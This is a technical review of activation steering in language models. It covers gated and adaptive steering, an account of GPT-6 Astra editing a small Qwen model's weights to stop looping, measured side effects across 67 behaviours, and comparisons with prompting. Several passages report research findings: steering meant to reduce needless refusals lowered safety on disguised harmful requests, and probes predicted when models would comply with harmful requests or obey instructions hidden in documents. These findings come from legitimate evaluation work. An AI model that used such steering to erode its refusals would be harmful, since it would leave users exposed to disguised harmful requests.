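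For difference-of-means vectors, SteerBoost had a macro-F1 score of about 0.80 on concepts it had seen in training and 0.72 on new ones. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and gives the three outcomes equal weight. SteerBoost was best at predicting which answers would become incoherent, so a developer could abandon a strength that is too high after generating only a few tokens. But its training labels record only whether an answer made sense and showed the concept, so it learns to classify a formal, fluent answer from the clinic as a success even if the answer gives the wrong day.

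## Steering only at the tokens that need it

A constant steering vector affects every token of the clinic's answer, including "Friday". The model already has the right day, so steering that token can only do harm. Adaptive methods try to avoid this by varying the steering strength between inputs or tokens.

### Settled tokens and decisive tokens

At many points in a text, the earlier words leave only one sensible continuation. Suppose an answer has ten such points, and the model gives a wrong word a probability of 0.01 at each. The chance of at least one error is then about 10%. If a formality vector adds 2 to the logits of all ten wrong words, the probability of each rises to 0.07 and the chance of at least one error rises to 51%. A real vector would favour only some of the wrong words, but it couldn't improve any of the ten choices.

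What the model writes at other points determines where the text goes. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, looked for these points in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They cut each response off after each sentence in turn, had the model finish it ten times from there, and counted how many of the completions showed a behaviour such as complying with a harmful request.

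On one prompt, the model complied in seven of ten continuations when its chain of thought began "Okay, so I need to", and in four of ten when it began "Alright, so I need to". A gap that large would appear about one time in four even if the openings made no difference. There is firmer evidence that the outcome is often undecided when the model starts writing. Depending on the model and the behaviour, ten answers to the same prompt included both outcomes on 23% to 88% of prompts. Kortukov and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Bigelow and others, who found that each token can change how likely a model is to give each possible answer to a factual question.

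### A condition that switches steering on

The simplest adaptive method is a switch. CAST, which Lee and others published in 2025, steers only if the input's activations point in roughly the same direction as a vector $c$ that marks some condition, such as a message from a patient. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, describe this as a yes-or-no decision. With an added steering vector, it amounts to

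$$x' = \begin{cases} x+\alpha v & \text{if } \cos(a,c) > \tau \\ x & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the activation for the input, simplified by principal component analysis, and $\tau$ is a threshold. Suppose $c = (1, 0)$ and $\tau = 0.5$. An input at (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with $c$, so the model gets the full push. An input at (1, 1.7) scores 0.51 and also gets the full push, while one at (1, 1.8) scores 0.49 and gets none.

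The switch prevents side effects only below the threshold, where the model writes exactly what it would have written without steering. Above it, the vector still pushes on "Friday" as hard as on the verb.

### A strength computed for each token

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues replace the switch with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that their method (DSAS) computes for each token at each steered layer. When the steering method is addition, the rule is

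$$x' = x + h(x)\,\alpha v, \qquad h(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta\cdot x+b)}}$$

The vector $\theta$ and the number $b$ come from a classifier. To train one for toxicity, the researchers collect toxic texts and neutral ones, average the activations over the tokens of each text, and fit a logistic regression that separates the two groups. They use averages because nobody has labelled which tokens make a text toxic, and a harmful sentence may begin harmlessly.

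For formality, the classifier would separate casual texts from texts that need no change. Suppose its learned parameters are $\theta = (0, -2)$ and $b = 5$, and the second number in the stream rises with formality. A casual stream at (2, 1) then gets 95% of the push, one at (2, 2.5) gets 50%, and an already formal one at (2, 4) gets 5%.

The gate needs little computation. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it takes about 8,200 arithmetic operations per token and layer, compared with hundreds of millions for the layer itself. It has 4,097 parameters to learn at each layer. AlphaSteer, a competing method that learns how the push should depend on the input, has about 17 million, because its parameter count grows with the square of the dimension. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues argue that having so many parameters makes AlphaSteer prone to overfitting when examples are scarce.

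In the DSAS paper's tests, adding DSAS to steering methods consistently improved their trade-off between reducing toxicity and preserving performance. DSAS also reduced toxicity more than CAST and AlphaSteer while preserving more of the model's performance.

A gate has to be trained to leave some tokens unchanged. When the researchers trained the gate and the steering method together only to make toxic texts resemble non-toxic ones, the gate's value was close to 1 for every token, which amounts to constant steering. They had to add a penalty for changing the activations of neutral texts. A developer who wants a formality gate therefore needs examples of answers it should leave unchanged, as well as casual and formal ones.

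### A strength that falls once the property is present

An earlier method sets the strength from the model's predictions instead of a classifier. Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, reasoned that once an answer has begun in Italian, the text so far will keep it in Italian, so further steering only risks making it less fluent. Their method takes four steps at each token:

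1. It computes the next-token distribution without steering, and again with steering at strength 2.
2. From each distribution, it keeps the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of about 0.5.
3. It rescales both distributions over the combined set of kept tokens.
4. It sets the strength to the KL divergence between the two, or to 2 if the divergence is larger.

In symbols, the strength at token $t$ is

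$$\alpha_t = \min\{D_{KL}(\tilde p_t \,\|\, \tilde p_t^{\text{steered}}),\; 2\}$$

In the earlier table for the four verbs, "tell" has a probability of 0.644 without steering, and "notify" has a probability of 0.644 at strength 2. Each distribution keeps only its most likely verb. After rescaling over these two verbs, the divergence is 2.7, so the method steers at the maximum strength of 2. Now suppose that after "by", "Friday" has a probability of 0.98 without steering and 0.90 with it. Both distributions keep only "Friday", so its probability is 1 in each after rescaling. The divergence is zero, so the method doesn't steer at this token.

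The researchers tested the method on an instruction-tuned Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. They steered it to answer in Italian, French, Spanish or Chinese while also being informal or unsafe. In most cases, the method gave the best balance between producing both properties and keeping the text fluent. The steering strength usually dropped sharply after the first few tokens.

Steering only the first token worked badly, however. Asked in English to name two types of desert biomes, the model began with "Due", Italian for "two", but then continued in English with "Due to the arid climate". Constant steering at strength 1 gave a proper Italian answer to the same question, with a perplexity 2.57 above that of an answer prompted with Italian examples. Steadily reducing the strength to zero lowered the excess to 2.33. At a constant strength of 4, the excess was 5.09 and the answer was nonsense.

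For formality, even weak steering raised perplexity a lot when the strength was constant or fell on a fixed schedule, so an adaptive strength should matter more to the clinic than to someone steering toward Italian. But a harmful change can also produce a large KL divergence. If the vector at strength 2 makes "close" (as in "close of business") more likely than "Friday", the divergence is large, and the method steers strongly at the one word it should leave unchanged. The method is also slow, because the model must predict each token with and without steering before generating it at the chosen strength.

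### Predicting what a reasoning model will do

A reasoning model may write hundreds of sentences before its answer shows the behaviour someone wants to control. Kortukov and colleagues argue that ordinary steering vectors are poorly suited to this case. A difference of means comes from existing text, so it yields what they call a detection feature, which responds to behaviour that has already appeared. They wanted a prediction feature, which indicates what the model is likely to do later.

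To find one, they recorded the residual stream at a middle layer after each sentence and paired it with its label from the resampling, the share of continuations that showed the behaviour. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to predict that share. They did this for six behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document, in four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each behaviour, they used 100 examples for training and a separate 100 for evaluation.

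The probes identified the more likely outcome 64% to 91% of the time, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and behaviour. Always guessing the same outcome would also score well when that outcome is much more common, but the probes' predicted probabilities were closer to the truth than the dataset average in every combination. For refusal, sycophancy and hidden instructions, the predictions were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points. A probe trained only on final answers, as a detection feature would be, predicted significantly worse. The gap narrowed towards the end of the chain of thought, when less was left undecided.

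In Future Probe Controlled Generation, the steering method built on these probes, the model writes several candidates for the next sentence, the probe estimates how the text would continue from each, and the software keeps the best candidate. The method doesn't alter the activations. It resembles block-by-block controlled decoding, with a value estimate that comes from the model's own activations.

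This method steered models with almost no loss of output quality. On an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it controlled the behaviour about as well as difference-of-means steering and preserved quality better. On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it controlled two behaviours that activation steering could not, and did about as well as activation steering on the other four.

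The text keeps its quality because the model wrote every candidate without interference, but this also means the method can only choose among things the model would have written anyway. If one sentence in ten leads towards the wanted behaviour, five candidates include at least one such sentence 41% of the time. If only one in 100 does, the figure is 5%. When the model always does the same thing on a prompt, the probe has little to choose between, and a vector that changes the activations may work better.

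### GPT-6 Astra's edit to a small Qwen model

GPT-6 Astra's edit to the small Qwen model that kept repeating itself shows how an adaptive steering strength can be built into a model's weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., 2026) first reported the edit. Before the edit, the model used up its 32,768 tokens without reaching an answer on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems.

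Shone and Dunlap describe an MLP neuron as a "context-gated steering vector", because its current activation $h_j$ sets how much of its output vector $w_j$ it adds to the stream. Astra computed its loop direction $u$, scaled to length 1, from just four pairs of short texts. It then replaced the output vectors of selected neurons with

$$w_j - \alpha\,(u\cdot w_j)\,u$$

Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, shows what this does at each token. All the changes lie along $u$, so they add up to a single push:

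$$x' = x + (s\cdot h)\,u, \qquad s_j = -\alpha\,(u\cdot w_j)$$

This is the fixed direction with a changing strength that ZhiW identified. Suppose one neuron's output vector has a component of 0.2 along $u$. On a token where its activation is 3, the neuron normally pushes the stream 0.6 towards looping. With $\alpha = 1$ the edit removes that push, and with Astra's final choice of $\alpha = 6$ the edit turns it into a push of 3.0 away from looping. On a token where the neuron is inactive, the edit does nothing.

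Astra edited 64 neurons in each of two layers. Each neuron's output vector has 1,024 numbers, so the edit covers 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model. The table gives the results in percent.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
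| MATH-500 answers that ran out of tokens | 93.0 | 33.1 |

On practice problems, removing the loop component from every neuron in the two layers raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%. A control edit with a random direction reached only 12.5%, so the choice of direction matters.

The edit did not teach the model mathematics. The unedited model already scores 44% to 52% on MATH-500 with its long reasoning mode off, which is the default, according to an independent test reported in Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026). On Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Astra also did not work from the weights alone. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, points out that it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. *Steer2Edit*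 had already described a general way to turn steering vectors into weight edits of this form.

Barry found a faster way to choose the strengths. He labelled tokens from the Qwen model's own reasoning as looping or productive, then had a standard optimisation method, linear programming, find the smallest set of strengths $s$ that meets two conditions as nearly as possible:

$$s\cdot h \le -\delta \;\text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |s\cdot h| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ on productive tokens}$$

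The first condition requires a push of at least $\delta$ away from looping, and the second allows almost no push where the reasoning is going well. With Astra's direction, the resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500 and changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's own edit, which scored 50.9% in the same test. With a direction computed from the model's own text, it scored 47.8%. This agrees with ZhiW's finding that Astra's short synthetic texts gave a better direction, but the gap is small, and the model's own text did slightly better on IFEval.

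The steering strength may not have needed to depend on the activations. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) fine-tuned a small number of the Qwen model's weights on the model's own correct answers. The training concentrated the changes on parts of the first three layers whose activations hardly vary, so an edit there acts like a constant steering vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the original model matched the accuracy of editing only those parts.

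With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's fine-tuned version scored 39.5% on MATH-500 and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. Syed's version stayed ahead at every limit up to 16,000 tokens, but at 32,768 Astra's edit led by 52.1% to about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength version of Syed's gave 62.2%. The two edits also differ in layer and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adaptive strength. A model that loops on 93% of problems needs correction almost everywhere, so little of a constant push is wasted, whereas the clinic's model would need correction at only a few words.

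### False alarms and wrong directions

An adaptive method is only as selective as its detector. Suppose one in 100 of the clinic's answers is too casual, and a detector catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 casual ones and 495 others, so about 85% of the steering is unnecessary. That is still far better than steering all 10,000. With DSAS, a classifier that can't separate the two kinds of text gives values near 0.5, which amounts to constant steering at half strength. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest skipping layers where the classifier does badly. A detector can also act too late if it responds to casual wording only after the model has written it.

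A gate can't fix a bad vector, because it changes only the vector's strength, not its direction. If the formality vector also makes answers longer, a gated version lengthens fewer answers, but the ones it makes formal still come out too long. Varying the strength can also change what a vector does, as Hewitt demonstrated with a vector that steered for four different tasks at four strengths. If a developer tests a vector only at full strength, it could do something else entirely when a gate applies it at 0.3 on one token and 0.7 on the next.

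## Side effects of steering on other behaviours

Longer answers are an easily seen side effect of the clinic's formality vector. The same vector might also make the answers less sympathetic or add advice the patient didn't request, and the clinic would learn of these changes only by measuring them. Most studies check just a few other behaviours. *SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark that scores "secondary" behaviours alongside the steered one, found that the amount of unintended change varied between models. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the most complete measurement so far, steering about 50 behaviours one at a time and scoring 67 behaviours each time.

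### Steering one behaviour and scoring 67

The 67 behaviours include empathy, thoroughness, giving examples and refusing risky requests, but not formality. For each behaviour, the researchers computed a steering vector as the difference of means from about 50 pairs of prompts. They did this for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and kept a vector only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was meant to change, which left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen.

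A side effect can show up only where it has an occasion to. Nobody will notice a loss of empathy in a request to fix a sorting function. The researchers therefore used six sets of 16 prompts, which covered ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, upset customers, creative writing and requests that might or might not be harmful. For each vector, they took five steps:

1. They found the widest range of strengths, from negative to positive, over which the text did not degenerate.
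2. They generated four answers to each of the 96 prompts at each of five strengths in that range.
3. A separate model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength rose, and took its slope.
5. They averaged the slopes over the prompts and multiplied the result by the width of the range.

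If $\hat\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope for behaviour $j$ on prompt $p$ while steering behaviour $i$, and $w_i$ is the width of the range, the effect of $i$ on $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i\cdot\frac{1}{96}\sum_{p}\hat\beta_{ijp}$$

Suppose the empathy scores on one prompt are 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 at steering strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. The slope is 0.13 points per unit of strength and the range of strengths is 4 units wide, so steering raises empathy by 0.52 points across the range. Repeating this calculation for every vector fills a matrix with one row for each steered behaviour and one column for each scored behaviour. Filling the matrix took about 128,000 answers per model.

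With 3,432 pairs tested on each Gemma model, a 5% threshold would produce about 170 false alarms if steering had no side effects. The researchers used a stricter test that keeps the expected share of false alarms among the reported links below 5%. Even so, 33% of the pairs showed a link on the smaller Gemma model, 49% on the larger one and 50% on Qwen. A vector typically changed between 22 and 33 behaviours besides its own.

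The median of these side effects was 0.20 to 0.25 points, depending on the model, but some were large. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the score for initiative (volunteering suggestions) by 1.09 points. Steering initiative on that model affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

A language model scored the answers, and a second judge from another model family largely agreed with it, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the answers that both scored. Agreement with a person was less consistent. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the rank correlation ranged from 0.30 to 1.00. It passed the study's standard of 0.70 on only four behaviours, including empathy. The matrix is therefore more reliable as evidence that side effects are common than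 as a measure of any particular one.

### Longer and terser answers

Many of the links follow one pattern. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards initiative raised the score for giving examples by 0.91 points, and steering towards minimal answers lowered it by 0.92. Both vectors changed how much the model elaborated, and the use of examples changed with it. A pattern of this kind gives each steered behaviour one number, $a_i$, for how far it pushes towards elaboration, and each scored behaviour another, $b_j$, for how strongly it responds:

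$$\Delta_{ij} \approx a_i\,b_j$$

This single pattern explained about 64% of the variance in the matrix on all three models. Answer length alone explained at most 19%, so longer answers can't fully account for the pattern. When the judge scored unsteered answers, the main pattern explained only 9% to 10% of the variance, so overlap between the judge's 67 questions doesn't seem to be the cause either.

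For the clinic, elaboration is the obvious side effect to check first, because a vector that makes answers fuller will probably also add examples, next steps and background. But checking elaboration alone would miss many of the significant links, roughly half of which stayed much the same after Ong and colleagues subtracted the elaboration pattern. That pattern accounts for most of the total effect mainly because it includes the largest effects.

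### Effects that differ by direction

Steering the smaller Gemma model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. This may be because a thorough answer to the patient can include the caveat that some results take longer than expected, while an answer that focuses on uncertainty may leave out other information.

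Such reversals were fairly common. Among pairs with a significant effect in both directions, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases (39, 95 and 53 pairs on the three models). Nearly all these pairs kept both signs when the researchers split the prompts in half and measured each half separately.

These pairs defeat the usual way to guess at side effects, which is to compare two steering vectors by cosine similarity. The similarity of $v_i$ to $v_j$ equals that of $v_j$ to $v_i$:

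$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \cos(v_j, v_i)$$

No symmetric score can correctly predict how steering for thoroughness affects uncertainty and how steering for uncertainty affects thoroughness, because one effect is an increase and the other is a decrease. A similarity of 0.6 between the two vectors would predict two increases, and −0.6 would predict two decreases, so one prediction would be wrong in either case.

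In the tests, ordinary cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. This is partly because cosine similarity is symmetric, while the effects of two behaviours on each other sometimes have opposite signs. But a perfect symmetric score would still predict 87% to 91% of the signs correctly, because it would get one right in each opposite pair and both right in every other pair. Cosine similarity must therefore also miss much of what happens in pairs whose signs agree.

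### Forecasting the direction of a side effect

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the two behaviours in a pair differently. The steered behaviour enters as its steering vector $v_i$. The other enters as a probe $r_j$, which estimates the judge's score for behaviour $j$ from the activations four or five layers later. A matrix $W$ links the two by predicting the activations at the later layer from those at the steered layer. The forecast is

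$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

where a positive number means that steering $i$ should increase $j$. Suppose the matrix turns the thoroughness vector into (1, 0) and the uncertainty vector into (0.6, 0.8), and the probes are (1, −1) for thoroughness and (0.5, 1) for uncertainty. Steering towards thoroughness then changes the uncertainty score by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. Steering towards uncertainty changes the thoroughness score by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The signs differ, as they did in the experiment.

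The researchers trained the probes and the matrix on 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. To test the forecast, they held out one behaviour at a time and checked the 10% of predictions with the largest forecast effects. The forecast got the direction of the effect right for 68%, 78% and 71% of these on the three models, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

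That is clearly better than guessing, but not clearly better than cosine similarity. On its own largest predictions, cosine similarity gave the right direction 66%, 75% and 67% of the time, and the researchers could not distinguish the difference between the two methods from chance. The new forecast ranks side effects from the largest decrease to the largest increase better, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. It also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

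The size of a side effect is harder to predict than its direction. The forecast gave the right direction for at least 90% of the largest tenth of real effects, but the top tenth of forecasts included only about a fifth of them. Some behaviours change a lot whichever vector is used, so a behaviour's average response to other vectors identified the large effects better than the forecast did. But measuring that average requires the steering experiments that the forecast was meant to avoid. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but a small forecast effect would not be a reason to skip a test.

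### Three kinds of specificity

The matrix gives every behaviour equal weight, but a patient would mind a wrong date much more than an extra example. Goyal and Daumé instead sort side effects by how they relate to the steering's purpose. Besides general and control specificity, they define robust specificity, which means that steering preserves properties close to the target even on unfamiliar or misleading inputs. They applied all three to two uses of steering.

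| Kind | Steering to reduce needless refusals | Steering to follow a supplied document |
|---|---|---|
| General | Stays fluent and keeps its knowledge and mathematics | The same |
| Control | Still refuses harmful requests | Still answers from memory when there is no document |
| Robust | Still refuses harmful requests in disguise | Still answers from memory when the document is irrelevant |

Needless refusals are a problem for a clinic. A parent who asks how much of a medicine would be dangerous for a toddler needs an answer, but a cautious model may decline because the question resembles a harmful one. Goyal and Daumé tried five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They included harmful requests with proper refusals among the training examples so that the vectors would not change those refusals. The table gives their results for the difference-of-means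 method, in percent, before and after steering. The safety scores come from a model trained to recognise harmful content.

| Model | Answers harmless requests | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on disguised requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 92 | 97 → 93 | 55 → 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 94 | 88 → 86 | 60 → 44 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 100 | 95 → 87 | 92 → 77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 81 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 44 |

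Safety on disguised requests fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method, although someone who looked only at the first two columns of results would probably approve all four vectors. General abilities held up, with a significant loss in only one combination. The researchers had chosen each steering strength by how well it separated harmless requests from plainly harmful ones, so the selection protected control specificity but not robust specificity. The accuracy caps in *How Far Can You Steer?* had the same weakness.

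The second use gave a similar result. Steered models relied more on documents that contradicted what they had learned in training, and they still answered well from memory when given no document. But they also became more likely to use irrelevant documents. If the clinic steered its model to rely on the patient's lab report, the model might also rely on a leaflet about a different test.

Steering a model for another purpose can also weaken its refusals. Ong and colleagues found that low similarity between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction was no evidence that the vector would leave refusals unchanged, so comparing the two is not an adequate safeguard.

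### Steering against social bias

Fine-tuning a model can change which outputs a steering vector affects. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (Raedler, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype.

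A combined score can hide whether steering reduced stereotypes or only made completions more relevant. Suppose a model completes a sentence about a nurse with a stereotype 40% of the time, a fair description 40% of the time and something irrelevant 20% of the time. One vector cuts the stereotypes to 30%, another cuts the irrelevant completions to 10%, and both raise the fair descriptions to 50%. Both vectors get the same score on a test that counts only fair descriptions, even though the second did not reduce stereotypes.

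The evidence about general abilities is more encouraging. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues made eight vectors for different kinds of bias, such as age, gender and race. The vectors reduced bias and affected academic knowledge scores less than the study's three other methods did. This is compatible with the other finding, because a knowledge test would not show which completions about the nurse had become rarer.

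### Shared directions

The most common explanation for side effects is that behaviours share directions in the model's activations, so a push towards one is partly a push towards another. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, turn this into a formula. If steering moves the activation from $x$ to $x'$, the collateral damage is the average squared change along the directions $f$ of all the other features:

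$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f\cdot(x'-x))^2\big]$$

Suppose there are two other features, at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A push of (1, 0) changes them by 1 and 0.8, for an average squared change of 0.82. A push of (0, 1) has the same length but changes them by 0 and 0.6, for an average of 0.18. When features cluster around similar directions, the damage depends heavily on the direction of the push. Nobody can list every feature in a real model, so the researchers estimate the directions where features cluster from the model's activations on ordinary text.

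On a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, this measure had a correlation below −0.9 with accuracy on each of six benchmarks. The correlation alone is weak evidence of a causal link, because stronger steering would probably raise the measure and lower accuracy even if neither affected the other. Stronger evidence comes from a method designed to minimise the measure, which gave up to 20% higher accuracy than ordinary vector addition at the same rate of steering success.

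Trait vectors overlap. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of −0.45 between the vectors for "concise" and "expert", and 0.46 between those for "casual" and "empathetic". The side effects can be mild. In *PERSONA* (2026), steering towards nervousness also made a model more careless, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness did.

Overlap between vectors can't fully explain these side effects, however. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the vectors for five traits were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.086, but steering one trait still affected others. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) made vectors exactly perpendicular before combining them, but this did not eliminate the interference, partly because hardly any of the training texts were warm without also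 being sycophantic. This left little data for distinguishing warmth from sycophancy.

Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about an invented character who loves owls and acacia trees. The training alone did not make the model express either preference. When they added a vector for loving owls, the model also named the acacia as its favourite tree in up to 60% of answers. The same vector had no such effect on a model that had not been trained on the documents.

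They then removed the owl vector's component along the acacia direction, but the acacia preference still appeared in up to 70% of answers. The documents for another character combined a playful way of explaining science with discouraging friendships. Steering towards the playful style also made the model discourage friendships in up to 70% of answers, or 60% after the same correction.

These are the highest rates across many layers and strengths, and the researchers created the links on purpose, so the figures don't show how often such links occur in ordinary models. They do show that a model can learn from text to link two behaviours, and that steering one can then bring out the other without any measured overlap between their vectors. If formal letters in the training data are often cold, a formality vector might also make the clinic's answers colder.

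### Spread through later layers

Taimeskhanov and colleagues separate the steering vector itself from the later layers' response to it. If steering acts at layer $\ell$ of a model with $L$ layers, the stream at the end is

$$x^{(L)} = x^{(\ell)} + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that the later layers add in response to the altered stream. Comparing two vectors at layer $\ell$ takes account of $\alpha v$ and ignores $R(\alpha)$.

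Later layers can greatly amplify the change made by steering. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), steering turned the activation by about 12 degrees at the steered layer and by more than 40 degrees at the last one. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), steering at layer 16 still produced a measurable response at layer 31, which varied smoothly with steering strength.

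The effects of steering almost certainly spread, but it is less clear how much of the spread consists of side effects, because the intended change travels through the same layers. The best evidence of spread comes from forecasts by Ong and colleagues. Including the matrix $W$, which stands for the layers in between, raised the rank correlation by 0.05 to 0.13 in all six comparisons. Spread could also explain how vectors at right angles affect the same behaviour, since later layers can turn different inputs into similar outputs.

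### Activations outside their normal range

Steering may also produce activations that the model never computes by itself, and the later layers may handle them badly. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes in its theory that natural activations lie on or near a curved surface, and that the output gets less reliable as steering moves activations away from it. To address this, *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) proposes a second network that learns what natural activations look like and keeps steered ones close to them.

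Unfamiliar activations may explain the damage to fluency at high strengths. They explain the side effects in the 67-behaviour matrix much less well, because Ong and colleagues stayed within strengths at which the text remained coherent. They also tried steering in random directions, at up to 7.5 times the usual strength, and the scores changed by only about 0.007 points. That check covered only a few cases, but if unfamiliar activations were the main cause, random directions should have produced side effects too.

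To explain their result, Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning squeezes a model's activations into fewer directions. Different behaviours would then share directions, so a vector meant to reduce stereotyping would also change unrelated outputs. Testing this would require measuring how crowded the directions are before and after fine-tuning, and checking whether the side effects grow with the crowding.

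## Steering compared with prompting and fine-tuning

Instead of using a steering vector, the clinic could add "use a slightly more formal tone" to the prompt or fine-tune the model on formal answers. Steering is worth its side effects only if it achieves something these methods don't. So far, the evidence that it does is strongest for removing unwanted behaviours and for strengthening prompts that only partly work.

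### Adding a concept and removing one

*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (Macocco, Rodríguez et al., 2026) compared steering, prompting and fine-tuning on four models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. In the first task, the models received vague requests such as "Tell a story" and had to include one of 60 concepts, such as carrots or golf. Prompting added a sentence naming the concept as the model's speciality. Fine-tuning trained a LoRA adapter on 400 sentences about the concept. Three steering methods, including contrastive activation addition, compared those sentences with sentences about other concepts. The second task was to remove toxicity from replies to prompts designed to provoke it.

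A judge model scored each text from 0 to 2 separately on the concept, fluency and instruction following. The researchers scored 1,200 of the texts themselves. Their scores agreed well with the judge's on the concept, fairly well on fluency and less well on instruction following, where the judge's scores tended to be higher.

In the base models, when steering added the concept, it also made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the request. One steered model wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. Prompting and fine-tuning added the concept more effectively and kept the text more fluent.

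In the instruction-tuned models, steering barely added the concept, and most of the text was indistinguishable from unsteered text. One possible reason is that tuning can make the most likely token much more probable than the others, so the same amount of steering changes fewer token choices. However, in the SteerEval tests by Xu and colleagues, difference-of-means vectors scored almost as well as a prompt on broad targets, even though all three models were instruction-tuned.

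The order was reversed for toxicity, which all three steering methods reduced more than prompting or fine-tuning did. This may be because the provocation in a prompt weakens the request for polite text beside it, while a vector acts on the activations directly. But toxicity was the only thing the researchers tried to remove, and they acknowledge that more sophisticated prompts might do better.

### Why perplexity misled

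Many steering studies use perplexity to check fluency. A separate language model reads the finished text of $T$ tokens and computes

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

If it gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4. If it gives every token 0.02, the perplexity is 50. Low values are supposed to indicate fluent text, but these examples from Macocco and colleagues show the problem:

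| Text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot", repeated | 4.3 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.2 |
| The opening of a story about a rabbit that dreams of the sun | 17.5 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.3 |

Perplexity ranks repetitive text best, even though it is the worst text, because the next word is easy to predict after a few repetitions. It ranks a grammatical but unusual question last. Across 48 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between perplexity and the judge's fluency score was zero.

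A much simpler measure, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, had a correlation of 0.81. The carrot sentence written twice has 6 different words out of 20, a ratio of 0.30, while the clinic's draft has 11 out of 11, a ratio of 1. The measure works because repetition was the main form of damage. It would miss subtler errors, such as changing "by Friday" to "on Friday", which leaves the draft's ratio at 1.

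These results weaken the fluency evidence for SWAI and for the adaptive method of Scalena and colleagues, because that evidence relied on perplexity. *How Far Can You Steer?* avoided the problem by measuring the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, which the model can't make more predictable by repeating itself.

### Prompts and vectors on 500 concepts

The best-known comparison also favours prompting. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a prompt for each concept. The table gives the combined score, from 0 to 2, for concept, relevance and fluency, which Yang and colleagues later adopted.

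| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.89 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that trains a change to the activations) | 0.74 |
| LoRA | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained vector) | 0.54 |
| Difference of means | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.17 |

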